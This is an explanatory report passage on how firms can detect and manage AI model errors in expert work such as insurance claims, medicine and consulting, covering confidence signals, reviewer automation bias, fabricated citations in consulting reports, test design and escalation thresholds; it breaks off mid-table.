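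Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models are biased towards their own answers. On average, models were 16 to 27 points more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared to come from the user. Software can correct for this with almost no extra effort by presenting the answer as the user's when it asks the model how likely the answer is to be right.

### Comparing the signals of doubt

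Stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect because any model can supply it, but it is coarse. In the tests by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the confidence figures from models that didn't reason first were multiples of five.

Token probabilities are the numbers a model calculates when choosing each piece of text. Michael and colleagues found that, for GPT-4o and two Llama models, these probabilities were about as well calibrated as stated confidence, or slightly worse. They become misleading when a model reasons before answering, because once it has written "the answer should be C", it is very likely to write C next, however poor the reasoning. Some providers don't release these numbers. They are more useful for short factual answers from small open models, where *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) used them to train models to abstain. This worked about as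 well as training on answers already marked right or wrong.

Asking the same question several times provides a third signal, because a model that lacks a fact often gives incompatible answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

In their later study, they had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice, then judge whether the two answers agreed. If they didn't, the system abstained. The results in the table are approximate, and the shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

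| Model | Right, without check | Wrong, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of GPT-5's errors but lowered its accuracy by 7 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check for all four models.

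Comparing a model's repeated answers works best for catching errors about rare facts, because guesses tend to differ. It is much weaker at catching errors that come from industry habits. If a model relies on the usual policy wording, it will probably do so both times, and both answers may leave out the same exception. Even with this check, GPT-5 was wrong on about one question in seven.

### Longer explanations win more trust

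People who can't see any of these signals have to judge an answer by how it reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 301 members of the public. Participants read a question and a model's answer with an explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right without seeing the model's own probability. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all long since replaced.

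Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers then varied the explanations, testing three lengths and three levels of expressed confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even though those answers were no more accurate. That is a particular risk in work like UNDERWRITE's, where wrong answers tended to be longer.

When explanations opened with language that matched the model's own probability, such as an admission of doubt when the probability was low, participants' estimates became more accurate and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This works only if the model's probability is a good guide to whether its answer is right. If a model assigns a 90% probability to a wrong answer about an unusual exclusion, matching the wording to that probability will make the error more convincing.

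## Why do qualified reviewers miss the errors?

Many firms rely on a qualified person to catch a model's mistakes. In experiments, reviewers catch some of them, but wrong advice from a model also leads trained professionals into errors. Reviewers have particular trouble spotting plausible but wrong conclusions and missing steps, which are common when models do expert work.

Reviewers miss errors without AI too. In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 100 debt cases that a California court had already decided by default judgment, the usual result when a debtor never responds. They found errors that needed correcting before judgment in 37 cases and inconsistencies that called for a smaller award in four more. A firm should therefore compare its AI-assisted review with the review it had before, which probably missed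 many errors.

### Doctors who saw wrong advice

In a 2025 randomised trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, which has since been superseded. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

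*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the doctors with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Both averages cover six cases, but only three had errors in the recommendations. If those errors didn't affect scores on the other three cases, the gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

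Every doctor in the trial had access to AI, so the trial couldn't test whether wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a simulated study of 223 health professionals, suggests that it is. Correct advice greatly improved the professionals' decisions, but incorrect advice made those decisions less accurate than they were without help.

Experience helps reviewers catch errors, but they still miss too many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

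| Radiologists | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was incorrect. The study was a simulation, but doctors make similar mistakes in practice. *Black Box Warning* cites research in which clinicians accepted a machine's incorrect diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and some patients received drugs they didn't need.

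### Consultants and financial analysts

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, is the best-known experiment outside medicine. It tested 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it worked faster and produced better work. The researchers designed another task that the model would probably get wrong, because the right answer depended on combining a spreadsheet with details from interview notes. On that task, consultants using GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it. A short training session on the model didn't prevent this. GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model might well solve that task.

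Financial analysts show a related weakness. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) found that analysts' relative forecast accuracy fell when they had more information to process, even though generative AI had improved their work. A machine-learning program given the same inputs did not become less accurate, so the cause seems to have been the analysts' limited attention rather than the quality of the information.

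Evidence about other professions is thinner. Courts tell lawyers to review AI-assisted filings carefully, but *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) points out that there is little research on how often legal AI fails, how serious the failures are, or how easily a lawyer could spot them. There seem to be no comparable trials with underwriters or claims handlers.

### Why careful readers miss mistakes

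A junior adjuster who writes a clear letter with exact clause numbers has usually read the policy, so a supervisor can reasonably take polish as a sign of care. A model's letter is just as polished when the model has overlooked an exception. In the BCG experiment, consultants who used GPT-4 on the difficult task reached the wrong answer more often than those who didn't, yet graders gave their recommendations higher marks on average. Fluent text plausibly makes automation bias worse, but the studies covered by *Augmentation or erosion?* didn't test this directly.

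Reliable systems also make people less watchful. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* describes how people in safety-critical industries gradually check less when automation rarely fails. If a thorough check takes ten minutes and one answer in five is wrong, a reviewer will find an error about every 50 minutes. If only one in 100 is wrong, the reviewer could work for more than two days without finding any, and would have reason to start skimming.

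This can cancel out the benefit of a better model. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, 3% of answers go out wrong. If a new model is wrong only 4% of the time but reviewers relax and catch 25% of its errors, the result is still 3%. Nobody knows how realistic these numbers are, because the experiments used far more errors than a good system makes. Doctors in the flawed group got wrong advice in half of their cases, and the advice was wrong for 30% of the mammograms after the first ten.

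Omissions, such as a missed legal issue or medical step, are even harder to catch because finding one means redoing part of the work. If handling an insurance claim from scratch takes 40 minutes and reading the model's letter takes five, a check thorough enough to find an omission uses up most of the time the model saved. A manager who allows five minutes per letter leaves no time to look for omissions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, so they probably check least in the cases that most need it.

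### Losing the ability to check

Reviewers can recognise a missing exception because they have handled similar claims. Juniors learn to do this partly through routine work, which is the work firms are most likely to give to a model. A firm could save money on its trainees for several years before it noticed that nobody was qualified to replace its senior reviewers.

The clearest evidence of lost skill concerns image recognition, not language models. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. Doctors working without the AI found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

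The concern that language models weaken professional skills rests mainly on argument. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who treat a model as an answer engine may not learn to form their own list of possible diagnoses, but the warnings it cites come from opinion pieces and surveys. It also cites experimental evidence that structured help from a model can improve immediate performance. Researchers would have to follow trainees for years to find out whether their skills suffer.

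### The Deloitte report

In December 2024 the Australian government commissioned Deloitte to review the computer system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises welfare recipients who don't meet job-search requirements. The final report was dated 4 July 2025, and the government paid A$440,000 for the work, according to Newsday (2025).

Seven weeks later a journalist sent the government a list of errors, detailed in correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. Six pages of the report cited books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that she confirmed did not exist. The report also cited an article by Carolyn Adams that appeared not to exist, and gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. According to the complaint, Deloitte had used Carney's article to justify a point about system design, although the article argues against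 excessive conditions on welfare. Newsday reports that Deloitte also included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, raised the alarm. Anyone could have run a library search and found that the invented books didn't exist, but only someone who knew the field or was suspicious would have thought to do so. Noticing the misuse of Carney's article required reading it.

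Australia's employment department had agreed to Deloitte's use of AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte had also used AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and it told the finance department that these tools had probably contributed to the errors. Completing a citation requires the kind of rare fact that models tend to invent, though it may sound like clerical work. The employment department complained that Deloitte's staff had apologised for "poorly transcribed" citations without telling it that AI was the cause.

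In a letter of apology that October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion." The case is therefore better evidence of people skipping checks than of careful checks failing. The department also didn't catch the errors before it published the report.

After the complaint, Deloitte's chief risk officer directed an independent review. Deloitte corrected the references, rewrote its summary of the court case and maintained that none of its findings had changed. If that is true, the false citations had contributed little to the argument. In the note accompanying the new version, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) mentioned only "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes." The department asked for the final instalment of A$97,587.11 back, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund.

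In November 2025 Deloitte faced similar allegations in Canada. Its healthcare study for a provincial government cited several fake papers attributed to real researchers, according to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025).

### KPMG and others in 2026

In June 2026, KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents. UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London had disputed the report's descriptions of how they used AI, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*.

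GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, examined the report's 45 citations and found that only five accurately identified a real source. Another 28 altered the title or other details of a real source, and 12 were too vague or flawed to trace (Sherman, 2026, *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*). The report also said KPMG's own research found that 55% of chief executives ranked AI as a top investment priority, when the true figure was 71%. A reviewer who checked only that the research existed would have missed this error.

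KPMG already had guidelines that required staff to validate content and verify sources. In August, GPTZero found invented citations in at least four reports from PwC's Middle East firm. PwC similarly told the Financial Times that it had quality controls it expected staff to follow, according to TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations*. *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) reports that Accenture was accused in November of up to 15 fictitious citations and case studies. Like the court cases over invented citations, these examples over-represent errors that outsiders can check.

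### What helps reviewers catch errors

Reviewers can write down their own answer before they see the model's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think first, using questions about nutrition. Together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. But people liked these designs least, and the participants were members of the public, not professionals. In expert work, even a short list of the issues a good answer should cover would give the reviewer something to compare with the model's answer.

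Checking each claim against its source would have caught most of the known errors in the Deloitte and KPMG reports, provided that the reviewer read the relevant passage. It would not catch omissions. There is also little evidence on how to get people to check. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) reports a survey of 380 Indian law students. Those who had repeatedly come across fabricated citations rated how often they checked at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. Finding fabrications may make students check more, but students who check more will also find more fabrications, and the survey can't show which came first.

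Another method is to plant known errors in the reviewers' work, much as airport security projects images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. Planted errors may keep reviewers alert, though for AI output this rests mostly on analogy. Their more certain benefit is measurement. If a manager plants S errors, and reviewers find s of them along with n real ones, the estimated number of real errors is

$$N = n \times \frac{S}{s}$$

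Suppose reviewers find 35 of 50 planted errors and 14 real ones. If they catch real errors at the same 70% rate, there were probably about 20, and they missed about six. This estimate is rough because, with only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 56% to 81%. It will also be too optimistic if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones. Planting only fake citations won't show how well reviewers catch missed exclusions. Someone also has to remove every planted error before the work leaves the firm.

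A second model can check the work before a person does. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) tested a critic that challenges the first model's conclusions on 500 expert-validated cases. Decision accuracy rose from 92% to 96%, and the hallucination rate fell from 11.3% to 3.8%. These figures measure the quality of the work that reaches underwriters, not whether underwriters catch the remaining errors, which come up half as often and have already got past one check.

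Asking the model to explain its answers is less dependable. Explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Researchers have also tried disclaimers, highlighting and descriptions of a system's typical failures. The experiments listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) include mazes and law-school admission questions, which are very different from reviewing a disputed claim.

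### When people and AI do better together

Reviewers can also make good advice worse. In a 2024 trial of 50 American doctors, those with access to a model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors in the 2026 Stanford trial likewise left out many of GPT-5.4's appropriate suggestions. A firm that measures only how often its reviewers accept errors will miss how often they leave out good advice.

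Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI. In one experiment on identifying birds from photographs, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73% alone, people scored 55%, and the two together scored 69%.

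This fits the idea that a reviewer has to be able to tell when the model is wrong. An adjuster who has visited the flooded house can use what they saw there to correct the model. A reviewer who has only the model's letter and the same file can add much less, unless they are better than the model at that kind of claim. Training and the way the work is organised may matter too. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent studies in which doctors seemed to benefit more from a model after AI training, or when the model was part of a collaborative process. But the wrong advice misled the doctors in Pakistan even after 20 hours of such training.

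## How should a firm test a model before using it for expert work?

A firm should test a model on its own cases, report specialist results separately, and fail any answer that contains a critical error, even if the rest is good. Public benchmarks can help a firm decide which models to try, but they focus on programming and can't include the firm's private rules. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) found that legal work made up 0.3% of the examples in 43 agent benchmarks, and management 1.4%.

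A firm's own test has eight steps:

1. Sample real cases, with extra specialist ones.
2. Have experts sort the cases into difficulty tiers before anyone sees a model's answers.
3. Write a rubric for each case and mark the criteria that an answer must meet.
4. Add cases in which the right response is to decline or ask for more information.
5. Keep some cases private until the final test.
6. Grade answers without knowing who or what wrote them.
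7. Run every case several times.
8. Repeat the test whenever the model, its instructions or its documents change.

### Building the set of cases

Closed files are the obvious source of test cases, but the decisions in them may be wrong, as the audit of California debt judgments showed. Two experts should decide each case from scratch, and a third should settle disagreements.

Test files can also reveal the answer. While building KWBench, Maloo found a contract file that described some terms as "Surprisingly loose", which was what the model was supposed to notice. Maloo replaced such comments with the raw terms. A firm should remove anything its staff added after the point when the system would see the case. It should keep irrelevant emails and not fill in missing pages, because live cases have the same flaws.

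Experts can sort cases by who would normally handle them, such as a trainee, an experienced adjuster or a specialist. Cases that are hard for people aren't always hard for models, so the experts should also label complications such as an unusual clause or conflicting court rulings.

The best model for one level of task may be a poor choice for another. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on Chinese-language medical questions at three levels. Scores ranged from 97.5 to 99.7% on guideline knowledge, from 29.2 to 65.8% on written cases that stated the clinical question, and from 18.2 to 44.7% on laboratory reports, where the model had to spot the problem itself. The levels used different formats and scoring, so difficulty alone may not explain the fall. But the models' order also changed, with Qwen3.8-Max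 (since superseded) coming third on the written cases and ninth on the laboratory reports.

Testers can create a case that the system should decline to answer by removing the deciding fact from an ordinary one. In the claim about the burst pipe and the flooded river, they could delete the photographs showing which water reached the kitchen. The system should then ask for that evidence. Testers should also keep the original claim in the test, because otherwise a system that always asked for more information would score well.

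Staff who adjust the system's prompt shouldn't see the final test cases. Ant Group's revised underwriting prompt did much better on the cases used to check it than on a larger set. The firm's contract should also bar the vendor from training on the test cases.

### How an average can hide a decline

Suppose 95% of a firm's cases are routine and 5% are specialist, and a vendor offers an upgrade:

| | Share of cases | Current model | Upgrade |
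|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cases right | 95% | 98% | 99.5% |
| Specialist cases right | 5% | 60% | 55% |
| All cases right | 100% | 96.1% | 97.3% |

The overall score rises even though specialist work gets worse. Over 10,000 cases, the upgrade prevents about 142 routine errors and adds 25 specialist ones. The firm loses money on the upgrade if a specialist error costs more than about 5.7 times as much as a routine one. That is quite possible, because a wrongly denied flood claim can end in a lawsuit, while a misquoted deductible can be corrected with a phone call.

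A random sample of 300 cases would include only about 15 specialist ones. On 15 cases, the difference between 60% and 55% accuracy is less than one correct answer. The firm therefore needs to add specialist cases. If it wants an overall figure, it then needs to weight the results by each case type's share of the firm's actual work.

Small declines in accuracy are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 55%, a firm would need about 1,500 specialist cases for each model if it tested them on different cases. It would usually need fewer if it tested both models on the same cases.

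### Critical errors and partial credit

A points total lets an answer's strengths make up for its weaknesses. That is reasonable if a letter only omits a minor detail, but it makes no sense if the letter denies a valid claim.

Zhao and colleagues give a case no points if the answer contains a safety-critical error, and KWBench gives zero if the answer misses any essential criterion. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a software test, instead caps the score of an answer that misses an essential property, for example at 60%, because strict pass-or-fail grading would make most models look alike. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) reports critical errors separately from the quality score and has experts define those errors before reading any answers.

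It is best for a firm to report the critical error rate and the quality score separately. It can then use the error rate to rule out unacceptable systems and the quality score to choose among the rest.

The list of critical errors should be short, because even small error rates add up over a long list. *MedFailBench* (2026) gives good medical examples, such as reassuring a patient who still has unexplained warning signs, or implying a change of medication without the necessary facts. An insurer's list might include denying a claim under an exclusion that doesn't apply.

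The list should also include critical omissions. On the laboratory reports, the models tested by Zhao and colleagues scored an average of 95.5% for avoiding the listed dangerous errors, but earned only 16% of the points for clinical recommendations. Testing only for dangerous advice would have made them seem much safer than they were.

Each criterion should check one specific thing. *Rubricon* (2026) also advises rewarding a correct result instead of a particular method, since experts can often reach the same answer in different ways. Experts should write the criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study in which replacing model-written criteria with expert-written ones made automated graders about 27% more accurate.

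### Changing one fact

In counterfactual testing, the tester changes one fact in a case and checks whether the model's answer changes as it should. For example, if only pipe water reached the bedroom in the original burst pipe case, the tester could change that to river water. The ceiling claim should then go from covered to excluded. If the tester changes only the owner's name, the decision should stay the same.

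A firm should test a model on pairs of claims, where each pair is two versions of the same claim and a change in the details makes one covered and the other excluded. The model should pass a pair only if it gets both versions right, because a model that approves everything would still get half of the individual answers right. In *InsClaimBench*, GPT-5.6 Sol missed about three in ten of these decisive changes.

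An expert has to check each altered case, because one change can have unintended effects. For example, moving the date of an accident to put it inside a waiting period could also bring it under an older version of the policy.

### How many cases are enough?

A firm that tests a model on 300 specialist cases and finds no critical errors still can't rule out a true critical error rate of about 1%. A model with a 1% rate has about a 5% chance of making no critical errors in 300 cases, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Over 10,000 specialist cases, that model would make about 100 critical errors.

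This is an example of the rule of three. If a test of n independent cases finds no errors, the upper 95% limit on the true error rate is about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

If a model makes no errors on 100 randomly chosen cases, a firm can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar cases is below about 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 cases without an error. With 300 cases, the limit is 1% if the model makes no errors and about 1.6% if it makes one.

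Medical researchers use the same rule when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for harm, and firms should ask how thoroughly their graders look for errors. If graders notice only 70% of critical errors and find none in 300 cases, the upper limit on the critical error rate is about 1.4%.

The number of cases should also depend on how serious a mistake would be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who initially thinks a model is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and for whom releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Under the paper's assumptions, the regulator needs at least 915 tests to rule out a harm rate of 1%, and 9,204 to rule out 0.1%.

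Running the same 300 cases ten times tells a firm less than testing 3,000 different cases, because a model tends to fail on the same ones each time. Measuring consistency still requires repeated runs, for example to calculate pass^k, the chance that a model gets a case right in all k runs.

Failures cluster, so testers can look for more of them near the ones they have already found. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that a small set of inputs caused a disproportionate share of three small models' errors, though the test problems were only school-level mathematics. If a system misreads one waiting period, the firm should write more cases about waiting periods. It should leave these cases out of its estimate of the overall error rate, because they would inflate it.

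### Using a model as the grader

A test with 300 cases, five runs of each and 20 criteria per case needs 30,000 judgments. At one minute per judgment, that is 500 hours of an expert's time, so most firms will want a model to do some of the grading.

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models do this. Thirty-eight professionals wrote 80 tasks in finance, consulting, physics and chemistry, spending 10 to 20 hours on each. They also wrote the criteria and made 7,347 judgments of whether answers from three models met them. Other experts rechecked 1,127 of these and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.912.

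The researchers then had models make the same judgments. They scored each grader on its agreement with the experts, minus a penalty for favouring some models' answers over others. GPT-4.1-nano's marks were 14.5 points too low for OpenAI's o3 but only 0.7 points too low for xAI's Grok 4. A firm that used GPT-4.1-nano to compare the two would have given Grok 4 an unearned advantage of almost 14 points.

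Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best single grader, with an overall score of 78.2%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B matched that score when the researchers adjusted how long it reasoned for each subject and type of criterion. Grading cost $41.46 with Gemini and $0.70 with GPT-OSS. Both models are now out of date.

The GPT-OSS grader came within 1.3 points of the experts' overall score for each of the three models, even though its judgments on individual criteria often differed from theirs. Its overly generous and overly harsh judgments must have largely cancelled out. A grader like this is therefore more useful for comparing systems than for deciding whether a particular answer is safe.

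ProfBench's scoring is less suitable for a firm to copy, because it awards points for meeting critical criteria instead of requiring an answer to meet them.

Rare critical errors need human checks as well as an automated grader. Suppose six of 300 answers contain a critical error, and the grader catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the sound answers. It will flag about 11 answers, more than half of them sound, and miss about one of the six errors. An expert should therefore read every flagged answer and a sample of the others.

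*PLawBench* (2026) chose a model to grade Chinese legal work by having three legal experts mark answers to at least 10% of the questions, then comparing three models' marks with theirs. A firm can do the same with its own cases. The grading model should judge each criterion separately. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), scores built up this way had a correlation of 0.54 with physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for scores based on a model's overall impression.

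The firm should also use the same grader when it compares systems or repeats a test. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a score 6.4 points lower than OpenAI did for the same model on one part of HealthBench, but it used a different grader and possibly different settings.

Answer length can also affect a model's score. Two models scored higher when Zhao and colleagues asked them for more detailed answers, so a firm should specify a length that its staff could use.

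### When experts disagree

In a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 judgments about whether an answer met a criterion, according to *JHealthBench-L* (2026). Some of that agreement was luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. With 75.6% observed and about 50% expected, kappa is 0.51, which is usually considered moderate and is somewhat below the agreement between experts in PRBench. The physicians' scores for whole cases differed by an average of 0.235 on a scale where 1 is full marks. An answer could therefore get 60% from one physician and more than 80% from the other, so whether it met a pass mark of 70% would largely depend on who graded it.

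Little of the disagreement between experts comes from some being stricter than others. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians and found that which physician was grading explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgments. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good answers and split on borderline ones.

Missing context or ambiguous wording in a case more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. But these problems explained only about 3% of the variation, so fixing them would leave most disagreements unresolved.

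Firms should use several graders for borderline cases and ignore small differences between systems. If experts can't agree on whether an answer meets a critical criterion, the firm should rewrite the criterion or decide what its policy is. A model grader's agreement with one expert doesn't settle the question.

### Profiles of ability and risk

The jaggedness profiles that Morris and colleagues proposed in January 2026 compare a model with people on each kind of task. For task i, the score is

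$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the model's result, $\mu_i$ is the human average and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the human results. To limit the effect of extreme results, the researchers cap scores at a chosen limit, such as 3 in either direction.

Two Gemini models, both since superseded, illustrate the method. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 in mathematics, well above the human average, and −1.02 in visual reasoning, below the average. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47 on the same tasks. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a model's scores, which was 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. This example only shows the arithmetic, because two tasks are too few to describe a model.

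An insurer could build a profile by giving the same property, motor and medical claims to its adjusters and to the model. The profile would be more useful than the index, which would be zero for a model that was equally bad at everything. The insurer should also keep the raw error rates, because the scores in the profile depend on how much the adjusters vary. If adjusters average 97% accuracy with a standard deviation of 2 points, a model with 91% accuracy gets a −3, but it would get a −1 if the standard deviation were 6 points.

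A firm also needs to know how much harm errors would do. Chawla, Singh and colleagues argue in *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains* that the risks of using AI are as uneven as its abilities. They had six models rate the risk and reward of 609 tasks in 27 computer occupations from 0 to 5, where reward means the time or money saved after expert checking. They then extended the ratings to health and legal occupations.

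| Occupation | Reward | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Video game designers | 3.91 | 1.50 |
| Information security engineers | 3.46 | 4.16 |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 3.77 | 3.41 |
| Lawyers | 3.36 | 3.97 |
| Medical transcriptionists | 3.76 | 3.39 |
| Pharmacists | 2.79 | 4.33 |

Risk exceeded reward in 99 of the 108 health and legal occupations. Most of the exceptions were support jobs.

These ratings are models' estimates, not measurements of time saved or harm done. Six experts reviewed a sample of the computer tasks and agreed with 97.2% of the reward ratings and 92.6% of the risk ratings, but they saw the models' scores and explanations first, which makes agreement more likely. A firm can use the ratings to decide what to test most thoroughly, but they can't replace the test.

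An insurance example in the study's instructions to the models gives the use of AI to determine liability from police reports and medical records a score of 4 for both reward and risk. The reward comes from organising the evidence, and the risk from misreading it or leaving something out. A firm could test how well the system organises evidence separately from how accurately and completely it reads it, and might approve the system for only one of these jobs.

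### Monitoring after launch

Before launch, a firm can run the system on live cases without letting its answers affect customers, and compare those answers with staff decisions. After launch, experts should regularly decide a sample of cases without seeing the system's answers. Complaints are a poor substitute for this check, because customers may never learn that the system wrongly denied their claim.

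The sample should again include extra specialist cases. At 30 a week, collecting 300 would take ten weeks. The firm should also track the mix of cases. For the current model in the upgrade example, overall accuracy would fall from 96.1% to 94.2% if specialist cases rose from 5% to 10% of the total, even if the model didn't change.

For each answer, the firm should record the model version, the instructions and the documents the model used. If errors increase, the firm can then check whether any of these had changed beforehand.

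Monitoring methods are still developing. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, held three workshops on the subject and heard repeated calls for more guidance. iason's summary of the agency's report lists difficulties such as detecting gradual changes in a model's performance, finding reliable correct answers to compare with its output, and piecing together records from separate systems.

No insurer, bank or law firm seems to have published error rates by difficulty tier for a system it uses, though such results would help. Hospitals have published more, including Penda Health's small audit. *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* (Griot et al.) describes an assistant built into a hospital's records system. It reports sustained use for finding information and writing documentation, but that doesn't show that the answers were accurate.

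### What testing costs and what it can't reveal

Experts' time is usually the largest cost. At ProfBench's minimum of 10 hours per task, 300 cases would take 3,000 hours. A firm working from real files might need only two hours per case, or 600 hours in total, which would cost $60,000 at $100 an hour. The cost of running the models varies much more. At the prices in Vals AI's legal research test, five runs of 300 cases would cost about $900 with Muse Spark 1.3 Max and $35,000 with Claude Fable 5.1.

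A small firm could start with 50 specialist cases. If the system made no critical errors, its true critical error rate could still be as high as about 6% by the rule of three, so the result wouldn't justify letting it act alone. But five failures would be enough to conclude that the system wasn't ready.

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that adding test cases doesn't correct an unrepresentative sample or a biased grader. Rubrics also miss errors that their writers didn't foresee, so experts should read some answers in full without a rubric.

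Testing the system alone can't show how well staff will use it. They may accept its errors or ignore its good suggestions, as doctors did in the trials. A firm that plans to rely on human review should therefore test staff and system together, under the time limits staff will have at work.

Past cases also can't show how the system will handle a product that is new to the firm or a ruling that changes the law. Experts need to write test cases for these before the firm relies on the system for that work.

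## When should the system decline or hand the case to a person?

A system should hand a case to a person when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of a review. If an error costs £20,000 and a review costs £150, the system should act alone only if it is right more than 99.25% of the time. We have little evidence that any model is that reliable on specialist work, and a model's stated confidence is too weak a signal to identify cases where it might be. Firms therefore also need fixed rules about which cases go to a person, and enough reviewers to handle them.

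### The routing rule

Let p be the chance that the system's answer is right, C the cost of an error and R the cost of a review. Acting on the answer without review costs (1 − p)C on average. If reviewers catch every error, sending the case to them costs R. The system should therefore act alone only if (1 − p)C is less than R, which means

$$p > 1 - \frac{R}{C}$$

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this threshold minimises expected cost when the system's estimate of p is accurate, and that costs rise as the estimate becomes more biased.

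Reviewers miss some errors, though. If they catch a share d, a reviewed case costs R plus (1 − d)(1 − p)C for the errors that get through, and the threshold becomes

$$p > 1 - \frac{R}{dC}$$

At d = 0.6, the threshold falls from 99.25% to 98.75% because a poor review is worth less, not because the system is any safer. Reviewers can also introduce errors. If they wrongly changed 1% of right answers, at the same cost per error, the threshold would fall further, to about 97.1%.

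The threshold depends heavily on what an error costs. The table assumes that each review costs £150. The last column uses the rule of three to show how many test cases the system would have to complete without an error before a firm could be 95% confident that the system meets the threshold in the second column.

| Cost of an error | Threshold, reviewers catch every error | Threshold, reviewers catch 60% | Error-free test cases needed |
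|---|---|---|---|
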